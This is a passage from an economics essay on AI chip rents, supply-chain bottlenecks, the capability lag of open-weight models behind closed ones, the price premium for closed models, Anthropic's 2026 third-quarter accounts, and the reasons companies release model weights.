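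Both estimates hold quality constant, which lets a smaller model replace a larger one. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, beat the much larger Claude Fable 5 on some tests, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Opus 5 cost $25 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, so a customer who switched to Opus 5 paid half as much per output token, even though neither model's price had changed.

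Repeated input can have the same effect. Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million for input it has already processed. If agents raise the repeated share of a customer's input from 80% to 95%, the average price per million input tokens falls 48%, from $1.40 to $0.73, and the developer's cost falls too.

Some of the fall must still have come from lower markups. Phillips blames cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told him that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the most. Customers' spending on tokens ultimately pays for chip rent, so rents can't keep rising if that spending stalls, unless investors cover the difference.

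A drop in token prices quickly raises the share of capacity a host must sell to break even. Silicon Data's index of token prices, which covers open and closed models, fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to 21 November. A host that rents a B300 for $7.59 an hour and can get 21.9 million tokens an hour from it, as SemiAnalysis did with Kimi K3, would need to sell 44% of its capacity to break even at the first price and 53% at the second. The real thresholds are probably higher, since most of the tokens in that test were repeated input, which sells at a discount. The index can also fall without any price cut if customers move to cheaper models.

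### Shortages and bottlenecks in the supply chain

New supply removes scarcity rent, but it does much less to reduce the income of a company that controls a stage of production few others can enter. The table follows an AI chip from the machines that print it to the cloud companies that rent it out. The lead times for fabrication, chip design and data centres are rough figures from Xing's *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). The margins come from the companies' annual reports for 2024 or the nearest financial year. Because they predate the 2026 jump in rents, they are a better guide to lasting power than to current profits.

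| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to enter or expand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | About two decades to develop | 51% gross |
| Fabrication | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | About 24 months to expand | TSMC: 56% gross |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for a new factory | Micron: 22% gross |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 80% of high-end AI chips | 18 to 24 months per generation | Nvidia: 75% gross |
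| Power | Local grid companies, a few turbine makers | Years, depending on the site | Regulators often limit grid returns |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, many neoclouds | 18 to 36 months per data centre | CoreWeave: 17% operating, with a net loss |

Nvidia's accounts help distinguish scarcity from control as sources of profit. During 2024, SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rent fell by about a third, from $5.78 in the first quarter to $3.91 in the last. Nvidia's gross margin rose slightly, from 72.7% in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to 75.0% in the next. As supply caught up, the companies that owned chips lost rental income, while Nvidia, which designed the chips, kept its margin.

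Memory makers are at the other extreme. Micron's gross margin was −9% in its 2023 financial year, 22% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Only three companies make the memory that AI chips use, but they have a long history of building too many factories in good times and then selling at a loss. SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that both memory and TSMC's advanced N3 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) were in short supply. The memory shortage probably accounts for much of the memory makers' current profits.

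ASML has the strongest monopoly in the chain, but its gross margin, about 51% in both 2023 and 2024, is lower than Nvidia's. It sells to a few very large customers that help pay for its research and plan their factories around its machines. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that TSMC also charges less than the shortage would allow. A company with a modest margin can still have a lot of power. TSMC, for example, decides how many wafers each chip designer gets.

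Electricity is a bottleneck in some places, but no single company controls it. Nscale had planned to rent about 23,000 GB300s to Microsoft at a site in Loughton, near London, from early 2027. It then lost Microsoft as a tenant there, and the grid operator has reportedly told it that the site may not get a connection until the 2030s, according to Patience. A developer in this position can look for another site or power source, whereas there is no alternative supplier to ASML.

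Cloud computing is the easiest stage of the AI supply chain to enter, because anyone with enough money can buy chips and rent a building. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still have advantages in software, customers and cheap borrowing. But a neocloud (a newer cloud company that specialises in AI computing) that offers only chips earns scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes from a shortage, which it loses when more data centres open.

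### Can other chip designers weaken Nvidia?

Nvidia is more exposed to competition than TSMC or ASML because its position rests on designing better chips than its rivals. Google already sells its own chips, called TPUs, to outside customers. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects those sales to reach $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes. Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of its Maia 300 chips from 2027. It says the chip will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading Nvidia-style systems, but the chip isn't out yet and the figure is Microsoft's own. The Information reports that OpenAI is in talks to put its own chip, "Jalapeño", into a data centre.

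Google's TPUs are the most proven of these chips. Patel says they handle all of Google DeepMind's inference and almost all of Anthropic's pre-training. Customers of that size can already do part of their work without Nvidia, which should limit what Nvidia can charge them.

Smaller customers have less choice of chips, partly because of the open models they run. Patel says DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 generation), so the model runs very well on those and poorly on Google's TPUs. He says the same of other Chinese open models, including Kimi. He thinks the design of these models is what ties customers to Nvidia, and that the common explanation, Nvidia's CUDA programming software, is mostly wrong. If he is right, each free model designed around Nvidia's chips adds to the demand for them, and Google would need popular open models of its own to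 compete for those users.

Nvidia is also trying to keep a large number of customers. Patel thinks its chief executive, Huang, steers scarce chips toward neoclouds because Google and Amazon design their own chips and could eventually stop needing Nvidia's. Nvidia also rents capacity itself. Under a five-year contract, it pays IREN nearly twice as much per megawatt as Microsoft does, although the two companies' contracts may not count megawatts in the same way.

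The new chip designs don't add manufacturing capacity, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all depend on outside manufacturers. If TSMC's advanced lines are full, every wafer used for TPUs leaves one fewer for Nvidia. More competition in design should therefore cut Nvidia's markup before it does much to ease the shortage, and some of the money may move to TSMC and the memory makers.

### Why owning chips doesn't guarantee a profit

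CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has chips that customers want but still has trouble borrowing. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that 96% of its debt carries interest of about 7%, because customers with top credit ratings have signed contracts for the capacity that the debt pays for. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which aren't backed by such contracts, now want 15% to 16%. In mid-October, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default jumped from about $600,000 to more than $1 million in one day, based on the rates Patience reports.

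A worked example shows how much the interest rate matters. Huang says a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. If the owner borrows the full amount, D, and repays it in five equal yearly payments at interest rate r, each payment is:

D × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

That comes to $12.2 million at 7% and $14.9 million at 15%. The table subtracts those payments from the revenues that Cape Fear Advisors collected.

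| Revenue per megawatt per year | Left over at 7% | Left over at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $9.7 million (IREN to Microsoft) | −$2.5 million | −$5.2 million |
| $13.45 million (Nscale's average) | $1.3 million | −$1.5 million |
| $18.5 million (IREN to Nvidia) | $6.3 million | $3.6 million |
| $40 million (CoreWeave, 3 to 6 months) | $27.8 million | $25.1 million |

At Nscale's average price, whether the loan gets repaid depends only on the interest rate. The negative figures don't mean that IREN is losing money, because construction costs vary, customers may pay in advance, and a building is still useful after five years. Including the costs of electricity and staff would lower every figure in the table.

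Short contracts look far more profitable, but an owner can't count on five years of them. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so an owner who borrowed assuming the first price would last was in financial trouble well before the loan ended. Old chips keep some value, at least while chips are scarce. Silicon Data still put the A100, launched in 2020, at $1.64 in November. But an owner's rent depends on how many better chips other companies have installed since.

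A five-year contract moves that risk to the customer, so lenders insist on one. In a July article on pricing chip loans, SemiAnalysis writes that most banks know little about the chip rental market and rely on a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating. It warns that lending will stall once the big clouds have given all the guarantees they can. In October, the neocloud Lambda nevertheless borrowed $1 billion against its chips, with an investment-grade rating from Moody's. The same month, Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, had to abandon its stock-market listing. Patience attributes the difference to whether a creditworthy customer has signed.

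He doesn't think CoreWeave is in trouble either, since the largest technology companies account for most of its future orders. SpaceX is more exposed, because Anthropic and Google can end their contracts on 90 days' notice. When Anthropic gave up the 50,000 H200s, SpaceX had to look for a new tenant at a lower price.

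## Why buyers still pay more for closed models

Closed developers can afford scarce chips because their customers pay more for closed models than open ones cost. They probably pay more because closed models are some months ahead, and because they come with tools, support and legal guarantees that a downloaded file lacks. The second advantage may sustain the premium for longer, since customers' habits and contracts may last for years and a developer has to win its lead again with every release.

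### How far behind open models are

Capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

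"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). The margins of error overlap so much that it may count as having caught up with both. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

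The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so "four months behind" probably understates the gap.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months from a different kind of data. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete half the time. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's results and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

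2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast deserves little weight because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the lag Epoch AI measures has grown from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026.

Both measures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures how long open models take to match each score a closed model has reached on 17 benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The recent lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

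The most likely reason open models lag further on private tests than on public ones is that their developers tune them to the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But the private results may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose software can make a model slightly worse, and because OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. The lag may be even longer in everyday work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from, though the analysis presents this as speculation.

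Epoch AI adds that closed developers don't always release their best models. Its measure compares only models the public can use, so it misses any further lead from models that developers haven't released.

### Where the gap is wide and where it is absent

The lag varies a lot by type of work. Mozilla's report gives these results, most of which come from the companies' own tests.

| Task | Open model | Closed model |
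|---|---|---|
| Building websites | Kimi K3: first in six of seven areas | |
| Working in a computer's command line | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
| Fixing real software problems | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Professional office work | Kimi K3: 92 Elo points behind | Claude Fable 5 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |

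Elo points come from chess, where they predict how often one player beats another. On the usual scale, a 92-point lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap is widest on long texts, where DeepSeek's model scored less than half as high as a closed model two months older.

Hacking is another area where open models lag by more than the headline figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months there as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the hacking lag as time for defenders to prepare. It estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

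General scores can also change quickly. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.2, nine points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 1 September, after Kimi K3 came out, Mozilla put the gap between the best open model and Fable 5 at two points on a slightly updated version of the index.

### Why a small lead can be worth paying for

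A difference of a few points on a test can justify a much higher price if mistakes are expensive. The better model is worth its price when

extra price per task < difference in failure rate × cost of a failure

Fable 5, a closed model, scores 5.4 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, an open one, at fixing software problems. Suppose a task costs $2.00 with the closed model and $0.30 with the open one. The extra $1.70 is worth paying if a failure costs more than about $31 ($1.70 / 0.054). At $100 an hour, an engineer who spends 19 minutes finding and fixing the mistake costs about that much. If the task is sorting customer emails and a mistake costs ten cents, the open model is clearly the better choice.

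Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents. He argues that people whose work depends on these tools will always pay more for the best one, and calls coding agents the first large market where customers keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence. He also thinks developers are right to put most of their effort into making their best models more capable, because this opens new markets.

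This argument holds only while open models can't do some valuable work well. As open models improve, they become good enough for more tasks, and buyers no longer have to pay a premium for those tasks. The premium survives if new abilities add hard, valuable tasks at least as fast as open models catch up on existing ones.

### Paying back a training run

Since the premium on any one model fades as open models improve, secret weights are an asset that loses value quickly. If a model costs $2 billion to train and leads for four months, it must earn $500 million a month above running costs to repay itself:

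income needed per month = training cost / months of lead = $2 billion / 4 = $500 million

In practice, income fades gradually. If it starts at m per month and halves every h months, total income over the model's life is m × h / ln 2. PitchBook estimates that a lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, and using that range for h makes the targets much easier to meet.

| How long the lead lasts | Income needed in the first month |
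|---|---|
| Full value for four months, then nothing | $500 million |
| Full value for six months, then nothing | $333 million |
| Value halves every six months | $231 million |
| Value halves every twelve months | $116 million |

These figures may still be too optimistic because they are based only on the lead over open models. If another closed developer catches up after two months and competes on price, the first may have only those two months to collect the full premium, and would need $1 billion a month. The training cost also excludes failed runs and experiments.

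Developers also shorten the commercial life of their own models by releasing cheaper ones. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer who was happy with Astra's results can now get them for about $15 instead of $100. OpenAI's revenue from that customer will fall unless the customer buys almost seven times as much work. OpenAI's costs per task have presumably fallen too, so its profit falls less than its revenue. Withholding the cheaper model would also be risky when a competitor could release a similar one within weeks.

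### What comes with a closed model

Economists have long observed that inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply economist David Teece's 1986 theory of this problem to AI. In Teece's theory, an inventor's profit depends on whether the inventor can stop others from using the knowledge behind a product, and on whether selling the product requires other things that are hard to get, which he called complementary assets. If the knowledge spreads easily, the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets.

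They argue that patents, copyright and secrecy won't keep capable rivals out of AI for long, but that control of six complementary assets might. These are computing facilities, the ability to serve models to many users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model. They cite as precedents Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's shop, all built on technology that competitors understood well.

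The 2024 paper predicts a highly concentrated market in which newcomers only build applications on top of the big companies' models. But newcomers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train their own models, and the OECD's count of developers has risen about fivefold since the start of 2024. The prediction looks more accurate for revenue, most of which still goes to closed models.

Feedback from users may be the most durable of the six assets. Anthropic can study how Claude fails in Anthropic's own products, subject to its agreements with customers. When dozens of companies host an open model, each sees only its own traffic, and the model's developer may see little of the total.

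### What developers say about using open models

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey that the research company ran with Mozilla in May 2026. It covered 1,494 software developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. Half of them used both open and closed models.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
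| Share of those users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Share of all developers who run them in production | 40% | 45% |

"In production" means in a finished product that people rely on. The 12-point gap in the second row is the survey's headline result. The last row is the product of the first two, and its gap is much smaller because more developers use open models to begin with.

Among professional developers who use closed models, the share with one in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. Among those who use open models, the share stays between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that a lack of money or expertise can't be holding open models back, since large companies have plenty of both, and blames immature tools for running them.

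That is plausible, but large companies also have security reviews, legal departments and existing contracts with big software suppliers, all of which favour products whose paperwork is already done. Mozilla's report notes that closed models usually come with a standard security audit, terms that satisfy US health-privacy law, and a promise not to keep the customer's data. A cloud company could offer the same guarantees with an open model, so this advantage doesn't depend on secret weights.

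Users of open models most often complained about the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. That figure probably understates how much quality matters, because developers who thought open models were too weak may never have tried them. Still, the main difference between people who gave up on open models and those who stayed was that those who gave up named operational problems more often.

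In its summary of the report, Mozilla says that changing the "harness", the program that controls what an AI agent can see, remember and do, can affect results more than changing the model. A good harness can in principle run any model. Lambert argues that closed developers benefit greatly from designing the weights, harness and serving system together, while an open model has to work in many different settings. But he expects companies that build a tool around an open model to keep that model, because setup is expensive.

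Prices suggest that closed models' lead over open ones is the main reason for the highest premiums. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% where open models were strong, while Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, its most capable model at the time. If the premium came mainly from habit and paperwork, developers could have kept prices high for older and smaller models too. Habit and paperwork seem to matter more for easy work, where Nagle and Yue found customers paying for closed models even when a cheaper open one scored higher.

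### Can the leaders keep producing a new lead?

If customers pay most for the lead, it matters whether the same companies can keep renewing it. Research compute, meaning the chips that developers use for experiments and training, could help them do so, as could AI models that do part of the research.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is

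loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

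One explanation is that AI is now speeding up its own development. The best outside evidence, though from a different company, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

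Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies about researchers. Ability depends on the compute used in training and on better methods, so if better methods alone are to double the overall pace, they must arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important,

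pace of discovery = √labour × √experiment compute

If compute stays constant, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Under the same formula, a rival with equally good researchers and AI tools but a quarter of the experiment compute would make discoveries half as fast. To keep up, it would need four times as much labour, and if AI supplied that labour, the AI would need chips too. The leader may also have a better model for internal use than anyone can buy. Korinek and Vipra worried about this feedback loop in 2024.

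It isn't clear whether labour or compute will limit research next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without causing a shortage of compute for experiments. That counts against the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, although he thinks a shortage could come later. If it does, the advantage will shift from the developer with the best model toward the one with the most chips.

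### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

OpenAI's sudden improvement may simply come from catching up on delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the recent pace should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

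Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits the idea of a backlog. He also reports worries about the small amount of test text and changes in how the models divide text into tokens, but thinks progress is probably accelerating anyway.

Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't cover this stage. A follower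 can therefore get much closer to the leader without matching its pre-training.

### Followers need much less compute

Followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. They know what is possible, read published papers, hire experienced staff and sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's data suggest that this saves a lot of compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the estimated training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within a point of it, with less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and none of these figures include compute used for experiments, but the errors would have to be very large to erase the difference in compute.

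The leading companies act as though rivals could copy them. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Azoulay and his co-authors would say that such secrets rarely last. Lambert thinks claims that self-improving AI will give closed developers an unbeatable advantage are overblown.

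Fast followers can still fall further behind, because a fixed delay costs more when progress is faster:

gap in ability = leader's speed × follower's delay

If open models stayed the same number of months behind while closed models improved twice as fast, the average gap would grow from 8 points to 16. Customers pay for the gap in ability, so the premium for closed models could rise even though developers of open models were copying advances as quickly as before.

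Public scores don't yet show the lead growing among products that customers can compare. Mozilla's report put the gap on Epoch AI's index at five points on 1 September, down from an earlier average of eight, during a year in which METR says Anthropic's progress had doubled. But one reading taken just after Kimi K3's release doesn't establish a trend, and the leaders may have had better models that they hadn't released.

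### What Anthropic's accounts show

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main figures from the third-quarter 2026 filing by Anthropic, a closed developer.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
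| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, but without the donation charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

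The accounts suggest that open models have not yet turned AI into a commodity. Kimi K3 came out in July, and in August Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter. At $5.7 billion a month, 9% of that revenue would cover the $2 billion training run in the earlier example within four months, though Anthropic's total research costs are surely much higher.

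There are signs of pressure on Anthropic's growth, which slowed from 144% in the second quarter. Revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is about 3.5% of revenue, so price competition had reduced Anthropic's sales only slightly by September.

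The cost of chips reduced Anthropic's margin more. The company would have earned about $700 million more if its adjusted margin had stayed at 19%, and it attributes most of the margin's decline to short-term compute. So part of what customers paid for better models went to the owners of chips, as the theory of scarce capacity predicts.

Anthropic is trying to avoid those prices by committing to chips for years ahead. Its purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments not included in that total. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

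If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, a third more than its current annual rate of revenue. One more quarter of 47% growth would take revenue past that level, though the company also has salaries and other bills to pay. But if open models caught up and Anthropic had to halve its prices, it would have to sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue, and its payments would stay the same. It could try to rent out the chips it no longer needed, as some AI start-ups already do, but it would compete with every other owner of spare capacity.

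## Why companies give weights away, and when they stop

Open models will keep limiting Anthropic's prices only if other companies keep releasing them. It's odd that any company does, because publishing weights that were expensive to produce lets any host compete with their developer, as hosts of Kimi K3 now compete with Moonshot AI.

A company that cares only about profit should release a model when

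margin on other products × extra sales of those products + other benefits > profit lost on the model

The other products are what economists call complements, goods that people buy more of when something else gets cheaper. Cheaper printers, for example, raise the demand for ink. The profit a company loses by releasing a model depends mostly on the quality premium. If an equally good model is already free, the company gives up very little profit by releasing its own.

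### Earning money from something else

Suppose a closed model would earn its developer $500 million a year. Nvidia, with a gross margin of 75%, could replace that income with $667 million of extra chip sales. A cloud company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales would need $2.5 billion. If that company won only a tenth of new cloud business, in line with its market share, the release would have to raise total cloud spending by about $25 billion. Giving a model away therefore pays best for a company that dominates the market for a complementary product, such as chips.

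Nvidia comes closest to this description. It releases a family of open models called Nemotron and gives up little income by doing so. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports tests by Meta in which Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on a benchmark for AI agents and Meta's own open model scored 61.8. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that open models also help Nvidia defend its chip business, because if many small companies train and run models, none of them will be big enough to design its own chips.

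Alibaba develops the Qwen models and sells cloud services for running them. Meta earns its money from advertising, which is less closely connected to open models. Cheaper AI tools might lead people to make more posts and adverts for Meta's apps, but that is hard to measure. For years, Meta had little to lose by giving weights away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes the company as saying in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

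A free model can also hurt a rival that depends on model sales. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) predicts that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity, putting pressure on margins at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public. A company with other income might welcome that, since its rivals would have less to spend on chips and researchers. Meta's October release, Muse Spark Open, is a model for coding and agents, the kind of work behind Anthropic's growth. Meta hasn't given hurting rivals as a reason for the release, and it would be a costly reason to act on alone, because Anthropic's other competitors would also benefit without paying for the training.

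### Reaching developers and users

Outside developers can improve a company's next model for free. Many who adapt an open model publish their training recipes, data and bug reports on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where the original developer can use them. Jamison and Yu contrast this with Linux, the free operating system, whose contributors improve the product itself, whereas an open model's users mostly improve its successor. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the company's Llama models to become the industry standard, which would have given Meta the largest group of such helpers.

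By releasing weights, a company can also reach customers who distrust a foreign service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The same month, Microsoft began offering DeepSeek R1 from its own data centres, so customers could use the Chinese model without sending data to a Chinese company. But Microsoft collected the revenue, so DeepSeek gained reputation and influence rather than income.

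A developer with too few chips has the same problem. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, other hosts could serve the subscribers that Moonshot AI had turned away. Unless the licence requires hosts to pay, a developer in this position gets users but no money from them. Moonshot AI seems to have planned the release from the start, so the shortage probably wasn't the reason for it.

Artzi asks who will pay for open models in the long run. Volunteers can write free software in their own time, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and electricity. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy is part of the answer, but admits that outsiders can't tell how much state support Chinese developers receive. If he is right, some releases don't need to make commercial sense.

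### A game between a developer and a later rival

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period game-theory model to work out how open a developer should be when a competitor may learn from it.

1. An established developer, which has no competitors yet, sets a licence fee (high or low) and decides how open to make its model.
2. A customer that builds products on the model decides how much effort to put into adapting it. More effort makes the product better, so people use it more, and the customer pays the fee on each unit of use.
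3. In the second period, a new developer enters and charges the low fee. Both developers set their terms.
4. The customer chooses one of the two models and adapts it, and people use the product again.

Openness makes an established developer's model cheaper to adapt, so customers do more with it and pay more in fees. But a new developer learns from whatever the established one has revealed, which makes its own model cheaper to adapt too.

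Customers' experience with an established developer's model protects that developer. A team that has spent a year adapting one model knows its weaknesses and would have to start again with another. Xu and colleagues call this the "data flywheel". GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, learns from every suggestion that programmers accept or reject. In the theory, that knowledge belongs to the company that builds the product. The underlying model doesn't improve, since large customers' contracts usually forbid model developers to train on the customers' data.

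Let η be the established developer's openness in the first period, Q the customer's effort, and k the strength of the flywheel. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, so the customer stays with the established one if its experience is worth at least as much as what the newcomer has learned:

k × Q ≥ η

The customer's effort in the first period rises with openness and falls with the fee, w:

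Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Here θ is what the customer earns per unit of use, and c is a cost factor. The paper's charts use θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Those values give these results for three strengths of the flywheel.

| Flywheel (k) | Best fee | Best openness | Customer's effort | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.8 |
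| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.5 |

If the flywheel is weak, the developer will lose the customer anyway, so it opens the model completely and charges as much as it can in the meantime. If the flywheel is very strong, the developer can open the model and charge little because the customer will stay. At strengths between about 0.19 and 0.24, the developer does better by hiding most of the model, since whether it keeps the customer in the second period depends on secrecy.

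Laws that require openness can therefore backfire. If a regulator forces the developer with a flywheel of 0.26 to be fully open, the developer can no longer keep the customer. It raises its fee to 2.5, and the customer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap", which applies only to developers with a strong flywheel. For a developer with a flywheel of 0.20, the same law raises the customer's effort from 1.67 to 3.13.

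The theory leaves out an important cost of releasing weights. It assumes that the developer collects a fee on every use, no matter how open the developer is, but in practice a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence can't charge the hosts that run them. The theory also assumes that all models are equally good and that the developer sells nothing else.

The theory's predictions are hard to check because nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues classify Meta as a company whose flywheel is strong enough for it to be open. Six months after they wrote this, Meta launched a closed model. A weakened flywheel would explain the change under the theory, but the theory could have explained Meta staying open just as easily.

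### What data from Hugging Face show

Jamison and Yu try to measure what companies gain from openness. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month, they counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built something on each model. They also gave each model an openness score from 0 to 1, the average of six ratings for its weights, licence, training data, design, and how easily others can adapt and run it.

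More openness attracted more developers, but the effect was weaker for better models:

effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × model quality

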